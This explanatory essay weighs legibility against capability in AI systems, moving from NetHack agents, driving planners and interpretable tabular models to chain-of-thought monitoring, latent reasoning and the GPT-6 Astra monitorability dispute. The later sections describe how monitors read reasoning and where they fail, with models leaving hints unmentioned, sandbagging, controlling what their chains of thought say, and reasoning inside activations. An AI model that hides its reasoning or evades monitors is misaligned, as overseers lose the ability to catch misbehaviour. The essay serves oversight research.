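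On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) says he believes this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In January he had been convinced that a model would need a handcrafted harness, the software that connects it to the game, similar to the fixed workflows some developers still give software agents. Instead, Astra wrote its own harness, including code for tedious tasks and files for its notes, and won on its third attempt. Kenny did not write or read any of the code, and being able to audit code offers no protection if nobody does so.

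Astra won as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, while the 2021 competition made entrants play every type over 4,096 games, so the win does not show how the two approaches compare on average. But the difference is hard to attribute to the choice of character alone, because only about one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached the tenth level of the dungeon.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) say that the wins so far, whether by bots or AI agents, depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They report that a system from their company, Antithesis, which sells software-testing tools, can find a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. The system combines search with partial descriptions of what to do, which AI agents can help to write. Finding a path by exploring many possible games is easier than surviving a single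 one, so this result is not comparable with Astra's. It does show that search, the more readable of Sutton's two methods, is still in use.

### Driving by rule

A rule-based planner beat learned ones at driving a simulated car, a task many researchers had assumed would favour learning. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested the planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. In each 15-second test, the planner controls one car and earns a score from 0 to 100 for making progress, keeping to the speed limit, driving comfortably and avoiding danger. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score to zero.

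The simplest rule-based planner they tested was the Intelligent Driver Model, which is more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the car in front and s\* the safety margin. The engineer chooses the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, the target speed is 15 metres per second and the margin is 20 metres. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, the car accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, the last term grows from 0.25 to 4 and the car brakes at about 3.2 metres per second squared, a result anyone with a calculator can trace to the shorter gap.

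Dauner and colleagues built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on top of this model:

1. It predicts where other road users will be, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
2. It draws up 15 plans, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
3. It simulates each plan for four seconds.
4. It scores the plans for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best one.
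5. If even that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

In the table's "reactive" test, the other cars respond to the planner's car, while in the "replayed" test they repeat what they did in the original recording. The imitation score measures how well a planner predicts the path the human driver took.

| Planner | Type | Driving, reactive | Driving, replayed | Imitation | Time per plan |
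|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 | 64 ms |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 | 100 ms |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 | 43 ms |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 | 27 ms |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 | 91 ms |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, plus a learned correction | 92 | 93 | 84 | 96 ms |

The old formula beat every learned planner at driving and was also faster than the three in the table. Learned planners were much better at predicting the human's path, but that skill did not transfer well to driving. When a learned planner controls the car, a small error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the planner makes another error, and the car may eventually leave the road.

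PDM-Hybrid, an early version of which won the 2023 nuPlan competition, combines a rule-based planner with a neural network. The network adjusts only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller does not use. The adjustment doubled the imitation score but did not change the driving. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the reactive driving score fell from 92 to 58.

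This is a clear gain for a legible design, but the conditions suited it. The simulator gave every planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything around it. PDM-Closed's scoring rules closely resembled the benchmark's own. In the reactive test, the other cars also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which made them unrealistically passive. PDM-Closed itself could not change lanes.

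In 2024 a planner called PLUTO, trained mainly to imitate human drivers, narrowly took the lead from PDM-Closed on nuPlan. Its best version also used hand-written rules to check the network's proposed paths before choosing one. The leading entrants in the 2023 competition had already combined learned prediction with rule-based checks. *Mosaic* (2026) is a framework for combining learned and rule-based planners.

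In early 2024 Tesla released driver-assistance software in which a single neural network replaced what the company said were more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. In late 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, said that it trains large parts of its system together but keeps intermediate results that engineers can inspect, such as the objects the car has detected, and uses a separate layer to check the planned path. The companies' cars also differ in their sensors and maps, so the effect of the inspectable parts on performance cannot be determined by comparing safety records.

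### Predictions from tables of data

Many important decisions need only a single prediction from a table of facts, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. She found that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the table's columns already mean something, such as age or income.

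Her quantitative example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Correcting these improved the predictions more than switching algorithms could have, and the most accurate models they found were simple ones, so legibility was a net gain. But a 1% difference can matter. If it meant one extra error per hundred decisions, a lender making a million decisions would make 10,000 more errors.

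Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- of any age with more than three previous offences

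Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Besides being readable, the short list gives staff fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence because COMPAS is a formula designed by experts, not a learned model, and Rudin thought it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula may have no advantage over a public one. Her stronger evidence on this task is that standard machine-learning methods, including complex ones, were also about as accurate as interpretable ones.

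The CORELS algorithm found the three rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is hard because the number of candidate lists grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin acknowledged that readable models can take more computing and more expert time to build. She thought this was worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model can cost far more than an analyst's time.

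There are good reasons to doubt that her result extends to images, language or agents. In a table, somebody has already chosen columns that matter, but a single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself. A rule such as "if pixel 40,312 is dark, predict pneumonia" would be easy to read but useless. A network has to build its own features from the pixels, and people struggle to read those features. Words have meanings, but those meanings depend so much on context that rules about individual words miss most of what a sentence conveys.

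Rudin accepted that deep learning has a major advantage in vision, but argued that designers could still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One approach is to have a model support its answer with similar known cases. The reader can then see which cases the model compared, but a learned network may still determine what counts as similar.

People may also most need to see a model's reasons when it works with images. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's lungs. The network might have been much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment.

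Agents add a further difficulty because each action changes the situation in which they choose the next one. A three-rule list can predict an arrest, but an agent that manages someone's email for a month will encounter situations that no table of examples covered.

### What a small tax depends on

Readable systems lose little capability, or even outperform learned ones, where people have already described the task in useful terms. Rudin's tables had meaningful columns, and nuPlan gave its planners the position and speed of every car. If those planners had started from camera images, they would have needed a neural network to find the cars, because nobody can write down what a car looks like from every angle and in all weathers. Only the steps after that network would then be readable. Preparing useful columns or maps also takes human labour, a problem long known as the knowledge-acquisition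 bottleneck, and a benchmark that supplies them doesn't count that labour.

NetHack seems to break the pattern, since the game is huge and the readable bots still won in 2021. Their programmers could code in survival advice that players had written down over decades, which the neural agents of the time could not use. Language models can also use that advice, which is probably the main reason the readable bots had lost their lead by 2026.

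Chess is the worst fit for the idea that useful concepts and a bounded task are enough for a readable system to keep up with a learned one. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation fell 250 points behind, even though the board is small, the rules are exact, and people have written about good play for centuries. Its developers had excellent features to work with and could test every change in thousands of games.

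The likely reason is that naming the right concepts is easier than weighing them. Players agree that an exposed king is bad and an extra pawn is good. But how much the pawn is worth when the king is exposed depends on where the other pieces stand, and no short formula covers every combination. A network can learn many of these combinations from millions of positions. The same would be true of other tasks with familiar concepts, if success depends on judging finely how those concepts interact.

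Competition also makes the capability loss in chess look larger. Stockfish could already beat any human player with its old evaluation. Someone who wants to know why a move was bad might reasonably prefer that version, since being 250 rating points weaker would make no difference to them. In a tournament against other engines, the same deficit would make it lose most of its matches.

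## Reasoning written in words, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when they wrote out their working. The strongest models might instead have been the hardest to follow. In the chess engine Stockfish, using a neural network to score positions had made the engine stronger but produced no reasons that players could read.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's model PaLM eight examples of school mathematics problems before asking it to solve new ones. When the examples contained only answers, PaLM solved about 18% of a standard test set. When they also contained the working, it wrote out its own working and solved about 57%. The network was the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from writing out the working. As with the rule-based driving planners, the more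 readable version also performed better, though it needed more computing to produce the extra text. Current models solve nearly all such problems.

### Why writing helps a network reason

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a huge number of calculations at once, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many steps can be done in sequence.

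Suppose five coloured cups stand in a row, and a model must read a list of swaps and give the final order. If it has to answer immediately, it can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Each doubling of the list needs another round of combining, but the model has a fixed number of layers, so it will fail on a long enough list. If the model writes down the order after every swap, each step is easy however long the list is. The model reads its own text back as input, so the text works as a memory.

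In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given amount of writing. In the table, n is the length of the input in tokens.

| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot track the cups for lists of every length |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at most |
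| About n | 1,000 | Can track the cups, or anything else with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Can also tell whether one point on a map of one-way streets is reachable from another |
| Any fixed power of n | No single figure | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing helps by showing how a transformer could imitate a simple computer, carrying out one machine step for each token it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, essentially all known results agree on the limit for transformers that answer without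 written steps. The limits in the first two rows rest on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe.

The theorem covers what a transformer could do with ideal settings, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal also used a slightly idealised transformer and noted that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

The proof implies that a transformer would gain just as much from writing in a private code as in English, as long as it could read the code back. Models write legible reasoning because they learned from human text, and further training could change that.

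### Two proposals that relied on readable reasoning

In 2023, two groups proposed to make AI safer by building agents around written reasoning. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued for "language agents", which store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to reason about them. They resemble the belief-desire-intention agents of the 1980s and 1990s, except that the language model writes the plans, which removes much of the manual work.

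Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents would avoid a common problem with reinforcement learning. A program that learns from rewards may pick up a different goal from the one its developers had in mind, and nobody can look up which one it learned. A developer can give a language agent its goal in a sentence, and can read or edit the plan that follows from it. But an opaque network still interprets the sentences, and if that network has tendencies of its own, the written goal only partly controls the agent.

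The design succeeded, and many agents now keep their notes and task lists in text. The safety argument has held up less well. In late 2024, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train the language models inside the agents, the kind of training Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had hoped to avoid. Written goals still guide these agents, but training also gives them habits that don't appear in their notes.

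In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed a stricter approach. They wanted systems that solve problems the way people do, through steps a person could follow and with limits developers could predict. Such a system could use a language model for small tasks, but its designers would minimize the reasoning that nobody could explain, which Leahy and Alfour called "magic".

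By the end of 2024, Conjecture had turned the idea into a plan for "cognitive software", in which people would write down how to reason through a task and leave only small steps to language models. The company does not seem to have published a comparison with ordinary agents on a standard benchmark, so it remains unknown how much capability agents lose through cognitive emulation. Meanwhile, most of the industry gave models longer tasks with fewer prescribed steps.

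### The price of keeping the text readable

Two experiments give some idea of how much capability developers lose when they require readable text. In one, the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues, requiring checkable solutions lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 20 percentage points, which doubled the number of mistakes.

The Chinese company DeepSeek set a weaker legibility requirement and lost less performance. An early version of its reasoning model R1 often mixed languages in its chain of thought, which made the text hard to follow. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that this slightly lowered performance. In a later test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little.

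The two taxes probably differ because checkable text is harder to produce than text in a single language. Text in a single language can still be long, rambling and full of gaps, so DeepSeek's model could reason almost as before. Kirchner's prover had to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, which ruled out some solutions it could otherwise have used. Developers will probably lose little capability if they want text that people can read, but they may lose a lot if they want text that people can verify.

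### Measuring what a monitor can learn

By 2025, developers were using chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. A second language model, the monitor, reads the agent's reasoning and flags signs of cheating or deception. This works only if the reasoning contains such signs, so researchers needed a way to measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour.

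OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which accompanied a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- In a process evaluation, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and the monitor must tell which one the agent used.
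- In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding test, and the monitor must predict it.

The score multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other runs that it does not flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 40 of those 50, so its true positive rate is 0.8. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so its true negative rate is 0.9. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

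A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that never flags anything scores zero, even though it is correct on 95% of the runs. Multiplying the two rates avoids a problem with ordinary accuracy, which would make a useless monitor look good whenever misbehaviour is rare.

Intervention evaluations also need to correct for answers the model would have given without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 15% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points, or three quarters of these answers, so it would be unfair to expect signs of the hint in all of them.

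Chance can still distort the results. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Monitorability seemed to fall late in a long training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the test was scoring random mistakes as deliberate. The test compared only 30 answers with the intervention to 30 without it, so a difference could easily appear by chance. The researchers now use 60% of the answers to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score.

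OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. One exception was a test of whether models adjust their ethical judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. After a model has answered, a follow-up question such as "did you do something sketchy?" can reveal more information. The new chain of thought was more useful to the monitor than the reply that followed it, which suggests that the models left less out of their reasoning than out of their answers. An auditor could limit the extra computing by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

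In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found gains from reinforcement learning, but they were much smaller when the training problems were hard. Trained models were also harder to monitor on difficult test questions, perhaps because they relied on hints without saying so when they could not work out the answer. If the same holds for agents, their written reasoning is least informative on hard tasks, where auditors most need it.

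Monitorability is a weaker standard than legibility by design. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness, where the text reflects everything the model computed, too strict and say it may be impossible to measure.

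### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. To measure this effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, using the average pass rate on three benchmarks to measure capability.

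In general, a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would need more computation to answer.

A developer could instead use the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer. OpenAI described the smaller model's loss of capability relative to that option as small, and its gain in monitorability as much larger.

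This result is more encouraging than the prover-verifier tax, because a developer can choose how large a tradeoff to accept for each task. The restaurant booking can go to the large model and the insurance claim to the smaller one. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model's results differed noticeably from the others', so some of the pattern could be chance. The benchmarks also resembled the models' training tasks, and a smaller model might lose more performance on unfamiliar work. It would usually take longer too, which the comparison left out.

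The option may also become less useful as models improve. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this kind of oversight could be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in it. A model that does well on either measure can more easily leave something out of its written reasoning. Better initial training and some changes of architecture raised the ability to work without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could raise the ability to control it. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

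*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored lower than earlier models on the company's own monitorability tests, according to the documentation quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

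### Training for informative reasoning

Developers could respond by training models to write more informative reasoning. The simplest approach would be to reward reasoning that a monitor rates highly, but rewarding reasoning for looking innocent can make it less informative.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a reward that involves no monitor. It measures how much a chain of thought reveals about the output that follows. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program calculates how likely each output is after its own chain of thought, and how likely it is on average after all of them:

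reward = log(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the reasoning)

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the first ends in answer B. The probability of B is 0.8 after the first chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, an average of 0.3. The reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought were vague and B had a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward would be log 1, which is zero. (For longer outputs, the program also divides by the number of tokens.)

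Two additions make the method safer. First, the training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so a model cannot do well by improving those that are already clear. Second, a penalty limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn rewards by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues measured the effect on capability using GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

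| Version | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME | Average reasoning on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 71 sentences |
| After training, tight limit on change | 50.8% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 81 sentences |
| After training, looser limit | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 115 sentences |

Accuracy did not clearly fall, and the gain on AIME is uncertain because the test had only 60 problems. The tax was extra length, shown in the last column. The model wrote 14% more under the tight limit and 62% more under the looser one. However, in tests of whether a smaller model would comply with harmful requests, its reasoning became slightly shorter while monitors became better at predicting what it would do.

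Anwar and colleagues also worked with a version of the model that they had trained to reason briefly, which cut its typical chain of thought from 681 tokens to 230 and its GPQA-Diamond score from 50.4% to 44.3%. Training this version for informative reasoning with the penalty raised the score to 46.6%, recovered about 56% of the lost monitorability and kept about 80% of the saving in tokens. The penalty was essential, because without it accuracy fell to 27.4% and the reasoning was almost four times as long. Poorly designed training of this kind could therefore greatly reduce capability.

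*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that three other training methods also raised monitorability on tests with hints and similar interventions. It cautions that the usual estimate of how often a monitor catches an intervention's effect is only an upper limit.

All of these experiments used fairly short tasks. An agent that works for a day takes thousands of steps, and Anwar and colleagues expect generating and comparing alternative attempts at such long tasks to take increasing amounts of compute. They also don't know whether the gains would persist through further training. For now, the evidence shows that a model can give informative reasoning with little loss of capability when it answers questions, but there is little evidence on how much capability agents would lose.

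### Whether the text drives the answer

An agent is legible by design only if its record drives its behaviour, and a monitorable chain of thought may not do so. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* recounts early research in which models did better after seeing worked examples, even when the steps in the examples were wrong. Some of the benefit evidently did not depend on correct reasoning, which gave reason to doubt that the written steps drove the models' behaviour.

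In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment similar to the lapse date one. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. On some tasks the answer often changed, while on others it depended little on the written reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues tested which parts of a model's chain of thought affected its answer. They had the model continue from successive points in the chain and measured how much each additional stretch of text changed the probability of the answer it had originally reached. On GPQA-Diamond, only 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought contained a stretch that clearly changed this probability by more than ten percentage points. For a smaller model making ethical judgements, the figure was 15%. After training for informative reasoning, the figures were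 43% to 46% for GPT-OSS-120B and 18% for the smaller model, but these increases were within the margin of error. The other chains of thought may still have been useful, since many small changes can add up, but often the model may have been close to its answer before it wrote anything.

The result was more favourable for writing code. Anwar and colleagues applied their training to a small coding model whose reasoning they had deliberately made uninformative, and its share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%. They then swapped chains of thought between the versions from before and after this training. Success depended much more on which version had written the reasoning than on which wrote the program, so the reasoning text drove most of the improvement.

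A chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the rest, an auditor would have read a plausible argument for the answer that didn't mention the hint.

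A chain of thought is therefore only partly legible by design, and how much it determines the answer depends on the task. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem suggests why. A model has to do part of its reasoning in the text when a problem needs more sequential steps than its layers can provide. Otherwise, it can settle on an answer first and write the argument afterwards. Recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times per word, increases the number of problems a model can solve before it writes the argument.

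## Reasoning moved inside the network, 2024 to 2026

A chain of thought can carry only a small part of what a network computes. At each step, the network computes thousands of numbers and uses them to choose a single token. If it holds 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each and chooses from 100,000 tokens, its internal state takes up 64,000 bits, but the token carries at most 17. Later steps can use many of the earlier numbers directly, but a result from the last layer can reach the first layer of a later step only through the token.

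Latent reasoning avoids this bottleneck by carrying out several steps of reasoning in the network's internal activations instead of in text. An auditor can't read those steps, so developers who require reasoning in text give up any speed or accuracy that latent reasoning would add.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), most of them at Meta, tested a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary model turns the numbers from its last layer into a token and uses that token as its next input. Coconut uses the numbers themselves as the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer.

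The method still needed written reasoning for training. The researchers started with problems that had worked solutions. They replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and continued until no written steps were left. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

| Test | Answering at once | Written reasoning | Coconut | Tokens or latent steps, written reasoning | Tokens or latent steps, Coconut |
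|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 | 8 |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 93 | 9 |
| Logic with many dead ends (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 | 14 |

Reasoning in text scored clearly higher on mathematics, though it took three times as many steps. Coconut scored almost 20 points higher on ProsQA, where the model must find a path through a web of made-up categories. A written chain has to follow one branch at a time. When the researchers made Coconut switch to text partway through, it gave substantial probability to several branches, so it was probably tracking more than one at once.

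### Recurrent depth

Coconut sends its numbers through the whole network again. Recurrent depth repeats only a block of layers, before the model writes its next token. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter model this way in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers process the input, four layers repeat, and two more produce the token.

effective depth = layers before the loop + (repeats × layers in the loop) + layers after the loop

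With 32 repeats, the effective depth is 2 + (32 × 4) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. The researchers varied the number of repeats during training, so a user can choose how many to run. Accuracy generally rose with more repeats but levelled off sooner on easy tasks than on hard ones.

Looping saves computing only if it replaces enough text. Suppose a developer takes an ordinary 60-layer network and runs the middle 20 layers three times, for an effective depth of 20 + (3 × 20) + 20 = 100. The network needs no more memory for its parameters, but each token takes two thirds more computing. If the ordinary network writes 500 tokens before it answers, it runs 30,000 layers. The looped network runs the same number if it writes 300 tokens. At 250 tokens it runs 25,000 layers, a saving of 17%, and an auditor has half as much to read.

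Looping adds much less depth than writing does. In this example, it adds 40 layers to each token, while writing 500 tokens puts 30,000 layers in sequence. But a few extra layers can help greatly with some problems. Tracking 1,000 swaps of the coloured cups takes 1,000 written steps, but only about ten rounds if a network combines the swaps in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length can track the cups for lists of any length and work out whether two points on a map are connected.

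### Looped networks against written reasoning

Saunshi and colleagues (2025) compared looped networks with ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. The looped networks did nearly as well on reasoning problems with a fraction of the parameters, but were worse at recalling facts, because storing facts takes parameters. Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance, fits this pattern. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. It runs its layers four times, which takes about as much computation as a 10-billion-parameter network, so most of the saving is in memory.

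Neither result shows that loops can replace written reasoning. Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested Geiping's model on arithmetic. Without written steps, extra loops helped only slightly, and the model fell well short of models that wrote out their working. The researchers also looked for intermediate results in the model's internal numbers and found limited evidence of a sequence that a person could follow.

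These models were small, and none of the comparisons with text used exactly equal amounts of computing. A looped model can also write a chain of thought, so a developer can move part of the reasoning inside the network and leave the rest in text. *Loss of Oversight*, a study that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, reports that experts disagree about whether latent reasoning architectures will become dominant.

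### Agents that exchange internal states

Teams of agents usually communicate in text. For example, a planner writes a plan, a critic reads it and writes comments, and a third agent uses both to solve the problem. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) tested LatentMAS, a method that removes the text passed between agents. Each agent reasons in numerical internal states and passes its working memory to the next agent, which continues as if it had done the earlier work itself. Only the last agent writes text. The method requires no extra training.

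LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as teams that exchanged text, and it cut the amount of text by 71% to 84%. It was a few per cent more accurate than those teams; the paper's headline gain of up to 14.6% was mainly over a single model. Keeping the messages readable therefore made teams much slower but only slightly less accurate. The tests used fairly small models and benchmark questions in mathematics, science, common sense and coding, so the effect could be different for agents that work for days.

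If a claims agent passed a case to a payments agent this way, an auditor would find no lapse date in the message to read or change. The method works most easily between copies of the same network, because the numbers would not mean the same thing in another network. Companies whose agents exchange messages with each other therefore have a practical reason to keep using text or another agreed format. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can most easily adopt latent messages, but it can also forbid them without anyone else's agreement.

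### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026) adds in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

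Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

If GPT-4 had, hypothetically, 100 layers, Astra's effective depth would be at most 200. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would still run through up to 200,000 layers in sequence, so Astra would have to write out its reasoning to solve long problems. Hashim concludes much the same from Pachocki's figure. But depth only limits how many steps a network can do in sequence. A better-trained network can make much better use of the same number of layers, so the figure is weak evidence of which shorter problems Astra can solve without writing.

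Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later, but the company had apparently not published a full description by early December. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

OpenAI was more open about the effect on monitoring. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, discusses monitorability at length, and The Stack quotes it as finding a "substantial decrease" in it compared with previous models. Even a monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, at most output lengths.

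OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about what to put in their chains of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. But when Astra had to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem that it needed to work through in writing, a monitor looking for such problems always caught it.

*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the reports about the architecture as rumours. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, Raschka thinks Astra writes less because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less. He points out that Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. Astra's greater capability probably explains some of the shorter reasoning,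 but it does not explain why Astra was also harder to monitor when its output was as long as Sol's.

### How much Astra can do without writing

Researchers can measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately, then estimating how long people would need for the problems it gets right. Taylor and colleagues did this with mathematics at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and Astra answered far faster.

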